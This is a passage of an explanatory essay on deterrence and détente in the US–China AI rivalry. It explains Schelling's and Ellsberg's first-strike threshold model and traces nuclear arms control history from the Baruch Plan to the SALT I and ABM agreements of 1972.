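# Deterrence versus détente in the AI arms race between the United States and China

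## What deterrence and détente mean, and how each can keep a rivalry stable

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are bringing it into their armed forces. Both also have nuclear weapons, and each treats the other as its main rival. Discussions of how to keep such a rivalry short of war usually start from two ideas that took their modern form in the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to about 1990. Under deterrence, each side holds back because it fears what the other would do in response. Détente, French for "relaxation", is a deliberate easing of tension through talks, rules of conduct and agreed limits, while the two sides remain rivals.

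In the theory that strategists worked out around 1960, deterrence and détente act on different parts of the same decision. That theory gives little support for treating them as opposing policies, one for hawks and one for doves, as commentators often do.

### Deterrence, and two kinds of stability

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect that it will fail or bring them more harm than gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as destroying an attacker's cities in response to a nuclear attack. Deterrence by denial makes the act seem likely to fail, as when a coastal state puts so many mines and missiles along its beaches that no invader expects to get ashore. Both depend on what the potential attacker believes, including how bad it expects peace to be compared with war. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 against long odds because its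 leaders thought the alternative was worse.

Deterrence is mutual when each of two rivals deters the other. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, which means having forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate, such as missiles on a submarine that the enemy cannot find. When each side has enough of these forces to destroy the other, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The United States and the Soviet Union had reached this state by about the end of the 1960s.

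A rivalry can be stable in a crisis and still drive both sides to keep arming. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Parking bombers in rows on an open airfield weakens crisis stability, because whichever side attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the American economist Thomas Schelling wanted forces that could sit out an alarm and did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory". Crisis stability discourages preemptive strikes, which a side launches because an enemy attack seems imminent. It does less to discourage preventive strikes, which are meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is an example of a preventive strike.

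Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressure to build more, or faster, because of what the other builds. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that a state that no surprise attack could destroy has time to wait, so it does not need to match a rival's arms in peacetime. One of his examples is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

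Much of the pressure to build comes from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and colonies. Germany built its own fleet, which the British saw as a means of invading them. Jervis grants that the German fleet really was an anti-British weapon, so misunderstanding was only part of the problem.

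### Détente and its instruments

Détente leaves the rivalry, and usually most of the weapons, in place. Its best-known instrument is arms control, meaning agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. In a 1963 treaty, for instance, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. Such agreements need verification, which means each side checks that the other is complying, for example by using satellites to photograph missile silos.

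Confidence-building measures reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes these measures as tools that even adversaries can use, provided they share an interest in avoiding accidental war.

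Agreement is hard to reach even when both sides would gain from it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The memorandum compared three outcomes. Britain would gain if only it built, be much worse off if only Russia built, and spend a good deal of money to stay in the same position if both built. This comparison favored building, but it left out the outcome in which neither country built. Arms control is a way to make that outcome possible, though one lasting difficulty is that no government can bind its successors to an agreement.

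### A threshold for striking first

The difference between deterrence and détente is clearest in the central problem of Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American research institute RAND. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

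A small model illustrates this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A state loses *a* if it strikes first, *b* if its rival strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. Its leaders think the rival will strike with probability *q*.

| The state's loss | Rival would have held back | Rival would have struck |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | *b* |
| It strikes first | *a* | *a* |

Holding back carries an expected loss of *q* × *b*. Striking first costs *a* whatever the rival had in mind. So striking first pays only if *a* is smaller than *q* × *b*, which is to say only if

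*q* > *a*/*b*.

Suppose a country would lose 100 if it were struck first (*b*) and 95 if it struck first itself (*a*). Striking first saves little because enough of the rival's forces survive to retaliate, so leaders would have to be more than 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. If *a* falls to 50 because a first strike can now destroy much of the rival's arsenal, a government has a reason to strike once it thinks an attack is slightly more likely than not.

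Daniel Ellsberg (1960) derived the general form of this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* and called it the "critical risk". Deterrence keeps it high by keeping retaliation certain, so that *a* stays close to *b*. Détente lowers *q* because leaders who talk regularly and know each other's rules have less cause to expect an attack. Arms control can do either. The 1972 Soviet-American treaty limiting missile defences kept the threshold high by protecting each side's ability to retaliate, while a ban on massing troops near a border would mainly lower *q*.

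To raise the threshold, Ellsberg recommended replacing vulnerable weapons with submarines, airborne bombers and mobile missiles, provided the new forces did not greatly improve America's own ability to strike first. The condition matters because a weapon affects both sides' calculations. His example was American missiles in Europe that were unprotected, fixed in place and slow to launch. A well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them on the ground, so they added hardly anything to the Soviet *a*. If America fired them first, they would do terrible damage, so they added a great deal to the Soviet *b*. With invented numbers, if *a* stays at 80 while *b* rises from 100 to 160, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Missiles meant to deter a Soviet attack therefore made one more likely, both by lowering the threshold and by giving Washington more to gain from going first, which gave Moscow grounds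 to raise its estimate of *q*.

The simple model assigns peace a value of zero, but a state can also lose from peace. If continued peace means a loss of *c*, the threshold falls from *a*/*b* to (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). Ellsberg listed things that could make peace look worse to Moscow, such as lost allies, lost prestige and uprisings at home. Japan's position in 1941 was an extreme case. Détente can also help by making peace more tolerable, which reduces *c*.

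Schelling found that fear does not build up step by step between players who calculate and know the odds, although the burglar story suggests it might. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, and suffering one −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

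Fear of an attack does build up between nervous people, because each one's nervousness adds to the other's. It can also build up between calm people who depend on imperfect warning systems. A crew that is determined never to miss an attacking plane will sometimes mistake a seagull for one. When leaders grow more afraid of an attack, they have reason to let the system react to weaker evidence. This makes false alarms more likely and gives the rival better grounds for its own fear.

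The inequality leaves out much of what starts wars, including accidental launches and misread warnings. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely showed an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. Ellsberg partly addressed such cases by wanting a wide gap between the value of waiting and the value of striking, which leaves room for bad estimates and unauthorised acts. The inequality also leaves out allies, although a war between the United States and China would probably begin over Taiwan and not with a sudden attack by one on the other. It also excludes the cost of the race, even though two rivals can spend enormous sums for decades while staying well below the threshold. Ellsberg described the framework only as "a machine for asking useful questions".

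### Why the two are not opposites

A government can buy submarines and hold summits in the same year, raising the threshold and lowering *q*. Each policy also insures against the failure of the other. A border clash or a change of leader can change the estimate of a rival's intentions within a week, but the submarines remain even if talks break down. Technology can also lower the threshold while relations are good, in which case the low *q* keeps the peace.

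Secure forces also make bargaining less dangerous. Jervis observed that a state can more easily risk trusting the other party if it could survive a broken agreement. NATO took much the same position in *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), known as the Harmel Report: "Military security and a policy of détente are not contradictory but complementary."

Past rivals have had deterrence and détente in different combinations. In the early 1970s, Washington and Moscow agreed in the SALT talks to limit their long-range missiles, while each kept the means to destroy the other. In the early 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they still had those means but had lost most of the détente. Around 1912, France and Germany attempted a détente that did not prevent war in 1914. *Jules Cambon and Franco-German Détente, 1907–1914* (Keiger, 1983) traces that attempt to Cambon, the French ambassador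 in Berlin. Cambon also supported the law that lengthened French military service to three years, because he believed Germany respected only strength and would negotiate more readily with a strong France.

The two policies can still undermine each other. Ellsberg's example of missiles in Europe shows that a deterrent can raise *q*. Disarmament can also weaken deterrence, and Schelling warned that considering surprise attack may reverse the usual answer about how many missiles to allow. Suppose that an attacker with equal numbers can expect to destroy 90 per cent of the other side's missiles. A ceiling of 200 missiles each leaves the victim 20 with which to retaliate, while a ceiling of 20 leaves two. The lower ceiling may therefore be less safe, even though it looks more peaceful.

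Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), reprinted from a 1960 essay, treats protection against surprise attack as something enemies can work on together to improve each side's own military position. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling compares them to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should pay for it, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same reasoning, a state may gain from visibly giving up some of its own capacity for surprise, or even from paying to improve its enemy's alarm system.

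### Three competitions under one name

"Military AI competition" covers three contests between the United States and China, and what counts as an attack differs from one to the next. (Whether "arms race" is the right name for them is a separate dispute.)

Cold War vocabulary best fits the contest over AI in weapons and command, such as drones that pick out targets, programs that sift intelligence for commanders, and software in early-warning systems. Horowitz deals only with such military uses. Horowitz's main argument is that a nuclear power highly confident in its second-strike capability is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces, though the evidence is still too thin for a real test. Verification is harder than it was for missiles, because an inspector can count launchers, but two drones that look the same may run very different software.

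AI in cyber operations finds weaknesses in computer networks, which an attacker can exploit or a defender can repair. The model's peaceful case, in which nobody strikes, hardly exists here, since governments break into each other's networks all the time. A government can punish an attack only if it knows who was responsible. It also cannot display a secret flaw in a rival's network as it would a missile, because the rival would fix the flaw. Brantly (2018) asked whether ideas of deterrence are unsuited to cyberspace. If punishment is weak there, deterrence has to rely more on denial, through networks that are hard to break into.

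The race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, takes place largely inside companies and depends on compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. The race need not involve an attack, but each government fears that the other will get too far ahead to catch, above all by reaching superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb had a similar fear. Such fear gives a government a motive for preventive action. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would base deterrence on that motive by having each power threaten to sabotage the other's bid for dominance.

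Stability in one kind of conflict may not extend to others. RAND, in a paper on deterrence across domains of warfare, considers deterrence successful only when an opponent has no incentive to start or escalate a conflict in any domain, or to spread one to another domain. Nuclear arsenals can deter nuclear war and still fall well short of that standard. They may even encourage smaller conflicts, because neither side expects the other to let them escalate to nuclear war. Strategists call this effect the stability-instability paradox.

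Cyber intrusions and the AI race can also destabilize the nuclear rivalry. An intruder in a nuclear command network may only be collecting intelligence, but the network's owners cannot easily distinguish that from preparation for an attack, so they raise their estimate of *q*. The frontier race affects *c*, the cost of peace. Suppose a government becomes convinced that it is permanently losing the race and puts *c* at 40. With *a* at 50 and *b* at 100, its threshold for a nuclear first strike falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, even though neither side's nuclear forces have changed. With *a* at 95, the threshold falls only from 0.95 to about 0.92, so fear of losing the AI race is far more dangerous when retaliation is already in doubt.

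## Nuclear deterrence and the first agreements, 1945–1968

The United States was the only nuclear power from August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Almost twenty more years passed before each country could clearly absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. Washington and Moscow tried and failed to put atomic energy under international control before the arms race had properly begun. Their first agreements came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war.

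### The monopoly and the case for preventive war

The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington less power than it seemed to. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 a year later, with too few crews and aircraft ready to use them. Secretary of State James Byrnes also found that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

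Some Americans, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb while the United States still had a monopoly. In Britain the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threats of war, and scholars disagree about what he meant. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted to prevent war by making a conditional threat. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that he publicly supported a form of preventive war. The two views may differ less than they seem to, because anyone who threatens to attack unless a rival gives way has to be ready to attack if it refuses.

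The best argument for preventive war, as summarised in Time's 1950 article *Background For War*, was that American superiority would never again be as great, and would probably shrink even if the United States kept building bombs faster than the Soviet Union. A lead in numbers means little once the other side has enough bombs to do decisive damage.

*NSC 68*, a National Security Council report to President Harry Truman in April 1950, argued against a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union. It predicted that an atomic attack would hurt the Soviet Union badly without making it surrender, and that Soviet armies could then take most or all of Europe and Asia. It also said a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home and would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. The report left room for a preemptive strike if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

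Even before it had a usable nuclear arsenal, the Soviet Union could deter the United States to some extent because its army threatened Western Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe also give less reassuring reasons for American restraint. The public was tired of war, planners did not know where to find many of their targets, and officials overestimated how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably continue until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe think a preventive strike could have become a realistic option if American officials had had better intelligence and been more alarmed about Soviet progress. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a leading power will always let its rival catch up.

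### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, shaped much of the scheme. He and his colleagues thought inspectors alone could not tell a peaceful plant from a military one. Under their scheme only the authority could lawfully run such plants, so any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a large head start if the system collapsed.

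The American negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, kept the authority and added penalties. When he presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for swift and certain punishment for violators and wanted the great powers to give up their Security Council veto in such cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

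Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

Baruch's and Gromyko's plans each required one side to take most of the early risk. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium supplies, while the United States could go on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue with the agreement. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it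 could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Inspection raised a similar problem, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have found the atomic plants that American bombers would need to hit. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that no inspection could guarantee peace. The Soviet position later softened. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, though under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval and went no further.

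Baruch considered the veto very important, but several American critics thought it hardly mattered. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the others could go to war without a vote.

Changing the order of the plan's steps would probably not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The United States was counting on its own bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take risks for it, and the disputes over sequence and inspection, though real, also gave both a respectable reason to refuse.

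### Why two arsenals are not enough

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and most commentators assumed that neither would dare to attack the other. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that this safety could not be taken for granted. A country deters a nuclear attack with the weapons that would survive it, so counting the weapons it has beforehand can be badly misleading.

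Wohlstetter criticised, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were in very strong shelters at ten different places, the chance that any one of them would survive was about one in a million. The costs also favoured the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft cost about $500 million over five years, and a missile costing $16 million might destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

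A retaliating force had to do much more than survive an attack. It had to be affordable and safe in peacetime. After an attack, its commanders had to decide to retaliate and get the order through, and its weapons had to reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that might be sheltered. A force that failed at any of these stages would not deter.

Wohlstetter wrote that when each side can destroy the other's forces by shooting first, the situation resembles a gun duel in a Western. He was especially worried about Thor and Jupiter, the liquid-fuelled missiles the United States was then sending to Europe, for much the same reasons Ellsberg gave two years later.

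Wohlstetter may have made deterrence look harder than it was. He reasoned mainly from what a well-prepared attacker could do, and the Soviet Union was far less prepared than many Americans feared. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a few missiles able to reach the United States. The Soviet arsenal was then at greater risk of a disarming first strike than the American one.

### Submarines, silos and assured destruction

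The first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960, carrying 16 of them. A submerged submarine was hard to find, which protected it from attack. It was also hard to reach by radio, as Wohlstetter had pointed out, so the navy began to relay orders through aircraft trailing long antennas.

On land, the air force put its new Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos several miles apart. The distance mattered as much as the concrete because it meant one warhead could destroy at most one missile. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires everything destroys about 500 missiles, leaving the victim with 500 and itself with none. Minuteman's solid fuel let crews launch it quickly, but they had less need to hurry if they expected many of their missiles to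 survive.

These forces left open how many weapons were enough. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, at first put more emphasis on destroying Soviet forces than Soviet cities. That aim had no limit, since every new Soviet missile was a reason to build more American ones. He came to rely on "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union even after a Soviet surprise attack. In 1965 he defined this as killing a quarter to a third of its people and destroying about two-thirds of its industry. He later lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the people and half of the industry.

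Pentagon estimates from 1968 show why he thought there was a sensible place to stop:

| One-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |

Doubling the number of warheads from 400 to 800 would have destroyed almost no additional industry. These figures include only warheads that reached their targets, so the whole force had to be larger to allow for losses, failures and Soviet defences. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 long-range missiles in silos and 656 on submarines, as well as several hundred bombers.

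By then the Soviet Union was building its own silos and missile submarines. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that neither country could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Deterrence had become mutual, and he said the United States could not regain a usable superiority by building more weapons.

### Arms control between enemies

Disarmament talks in the 1950s had mostly treated weapons as the cause of danger and their abolition as the goal. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, started instead from enemies' shared interest in avoiding war. It used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive if it came, or cheaper to prepare for.

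On this view, an agreement could be an informal understanding that each government would hold back if the other did, and it did not have to reduce the number of weapons. In April 1964, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain announced parallel cuts in their production of fissile material for bombs.

Wohlstetter was more cautious. He supported partial agreements on inspection and limits, but warned that relaxing tension is hard to distinguish from relaxing one's guard. He argued that well-protected forces made such agreements safer, because a cheater would have to hide many weapons to gain an advantage. If both sides had only a few vulnerable weapons, hiding a handful might be enough.

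### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to make up for his country's shortage of long-range missiles by placing shorter-range ones near the United States.

President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs recommended bombing the missile sites in Cuba and then invading. The United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, but air force commanders could not promise to destroy every missile, and one surviving missile might be enough to destroy an American city. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev avoided a confrontation at sea, and on 28 October he agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

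Both leaders were plainly afraid of nuclear war, and the fear made them more careful. Kennedy's caution also counts against the strictest version of Wohlstetter's argument, since a small and vulnerable Soviet force was enough to restrain him. The risk of losing a city may deter leaders even when they aren't certain of retaliation.

The greatest dangers came from events that neither leader had ordered. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb the responsible missile site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. The same day another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. At sea, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear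 torpedo. According to some accounts from the submarine's crew, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo before another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down.

The US government also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. An American landing might therefore have led to nuclear war even though Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid one. Two years earlier, Schelling had complained that analysts were leaving accidental war to novelists. Wohlstetter had also warned that dispersing forces and keeping them on high alert protects them from surprise attack but can make accidents more likely.

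### The agreements of 1963 and 1968

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated. He announced his final decision to withdraw the missiles over Moscow radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link for written messages. It could help only if the leaders used it honestly. They first used it in a crisis during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when Washington explained the movements of American warships and aircraft in the Mediterranean.

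In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A complete ban had failed over inspection, which had also divided them in 1946. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The partial ban avoided the dispute because each side could detect the forbidden tests from outside the other's borders.

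The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground testing to win their support. The United States eventually carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

China refused to sign the test ban treaty and tested its first bomb in October 1964. Kennedy had considered using force to prevent this, as some Americans had proposed doing against the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly. In July 1963, during the test ban talks in Moscow, he told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would cooperate against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and President Lyndon Johnson later decided against an unprovoked American attack.

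The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. It recognised only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, because they had tested a device before 1967. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear material. In return they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but the treaty set no deadline and did not limit their arsenals.

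The 1968 treaty provided for inspection mainly in countries without nuclear weapons, although Baruch had wanted it everywhere. India objected to this inequality and never joined. The United States and the Soviet Union found the treaty easier to accept than any limit on their own forces, because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons and neither had to give any up.

### Stability as a reason to build

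The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, four years after the first agreements. The historian Benjamin Wilson thinks the scientists and strategists who promoted stability share responsibility for the build-up. In *Strange Stability* (2025), he argues that they presented themselves as independent opponents of the arms race while serving the military industry that profited from it. Many of the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing the weapons, according to the Publishers Weekly review of the book.

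The theory could serve as a reason to build more weapons, because if a force has to survive any plausible attack, each improvement in the enemy's missiles can justify a new generation of one's own. Wohlstetter had criticised matching the enemy weapon for weapon, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which introduced his article to supporters of the air force, concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming".

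A financial interest does not make an argument wrong, however. Submarines were harder to destroy than bombers on a runway. McNamara also used assured destruction to turn down requests for more weapons. The head of the Strategic Air Command had wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara stopped at 1,000. But some White House advisers thought a few hundred would have been enough, and it is hard to explain from McNamara's own figures why the country needed 31,000 warheads. Wilson's criticism is therefore stronger against the size of the arsenal than against the move to submarines and silos.

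## Détente between the United States and the Soviet Union, and what ended it, 1969–1991

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in long-range land-based missiles and still building more. The United States had about three times as many warheads, but neither country could attack the other and expect to escape ruin. Over the next ten years they negotiated the first limits on their main nuclear forces, but both arsenals kept growing, and détente was over by 1980. The deepest cuts came in treaties of 1987 and 1991, when the Soviet Union was changing and then close to collapse.

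### Why both governments wanted détente

Soviet leaders now had the rough nuclear equality they had lacked during the Cuban missile crisis, and they wanted Washington to acknowledge it. Their economy was slowing, and they hoped for Western grain and machinery. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a small island in the Ussuri River, which raised the prospect of a war with China while the Soviet Union still faced NATO in Europe.

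Americans were tired of paying for the war in Vietnam, and Congress was growing hostile to new weapons. In August 1969 a Senate attempt to stop Safeguard, a planned missile defence system, failed by one vote. Both governments also feared nuclear war. In 1972 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told senators that more military power no longer brought either side a matching gain in political strength (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

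The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) nearly began under President Johnson, who called them off when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. They opened in Helsinki in November 1969. *SALT Treaties* points out that the delay gave the United States time to develop missiles with several warheads before the Soviet Union had any.

### Linkage

Nixon and Kissinger planned to tie arms talks to Soviet behaviour elsewhere, a policy known as linkage. Nixon explained it in a letter of 4 February 1969, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. He did not believe that the two countries could cooperate for long on one issue while confronting each other on another. Because Moscow wanted arms talks, he thought Washington should time them partly according to progress in the Middle East and Vietnam.

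Kissinger explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said he could hardly think of a dangerous incident in the previous twenty years that the balance of arms had caused, but political conflicts had caused many. Arms control by itself, he said, might become a "safety valve" that made those conflicts safer to pursue. Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency disagreed. They wanted to keep arms control separate from political disputes, because the Vietnam War would end one day and nuclear weapons would not go away. Their argument holds even if Kissinger was right about the causes of crises, since limits on weapons are most useful when relations are bad.

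The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Nixon's advisers that he saw no direct connection between arms talks and other disputes. An American diplomat who studied Nixon's first meeting with Dobrynin thought the Soviets were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Linkage achieved nothing on Vietnam. The Soviet Union armed North Vietnam but had limited influence over its negotiators, so it could not easily deliver what Washington demanded.

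Linkage was more likely to work where the Soviet government wanted something specific that Washington could withhold. In *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan report, drawing on Nixon's secret White House recordings from 1971, that Kissinger believed Moscow's wish for a Berlin settlement gave him leverage in the arms talks. He was ready to delay the Berlin negotiations even if that brought down the West German government, an American ally. He also thought that the new American contacts with China would let Washington "whipsaw the two of them".

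In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a major offensive with Soviet weapons. Nixon resumed the bombing of North Vietnam and mined its harbours weeks before he was due in Moscow. Henry A. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* describes this as a threat to everything the two governments had been trying to build. Soviet leaders received him anyway. By then each side wanted the arms agreements more than it wanted to punish the other over Vietnam, so neither could credibly threaten to abandon them.

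### The missile limits of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, known together as SALT I. One, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and shipyards but not missiles inside warehouses.

| Most each side could have | United States | Soviet Union |
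|---|---|---|
| Land-based silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile tubes | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The silo figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the others come from the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). To reach its submarine ceiling, each side had to scrap one older launcher for each new one it added. The United States could therefore have at most 1,710 launchers in total, and the Soviet Union 2,358.

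The Soviet ceilings were higher because the Soviet Union was still building missiles and the United States was not. The United States also had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and more warheads. Marshall Wright, a White House official, predicted that few voters would follow this reasoning and that most would ask, "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

Each country monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, which diplomats called "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with them or hide weapons from them. This avoided the dispute over foreign inspectors that had wrecked the Baruch Plan and prevented a complete test ban.

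The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles and had no end date. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so they could not grow into a national defence. In 1974 the two governments reduced this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States built a site in North Dakota that it closed within months of completing it.

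The two governments promised not to defend their own people against missiles because a modest defence is much more useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose each country has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and a defence that can stop 90. If one country fires all 1,000, the other's defence hardly matters, because 910 get through. But if a country strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles in their silos, the enemy has only 100 left to fire back, and the attacker's defence stops all but ten of them. In the threshold model, missile defence therefore lowers *a*, the cost of striking first. It also encourages the rival to build more missiles to make up for those the defence might stop.

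Critics thought it immoral to leave citizens exposed by choice. President Ronald Reagan took up that argument in March 1983, when he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a defence partly based in space. A perfect defence on both sides would have been better than mutual vulnerability, but nobody knew how to build one, and the example above shows why an imperfect one could be dangerous. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

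### Rules for ships, crises and Europe

American and Soviet warships had long followed each other, sometimes aiming guns or cutting across each other's paths. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement and signed it in Moscow in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and banned mock attacks. The navies also agreed to meet every year to review complaints.

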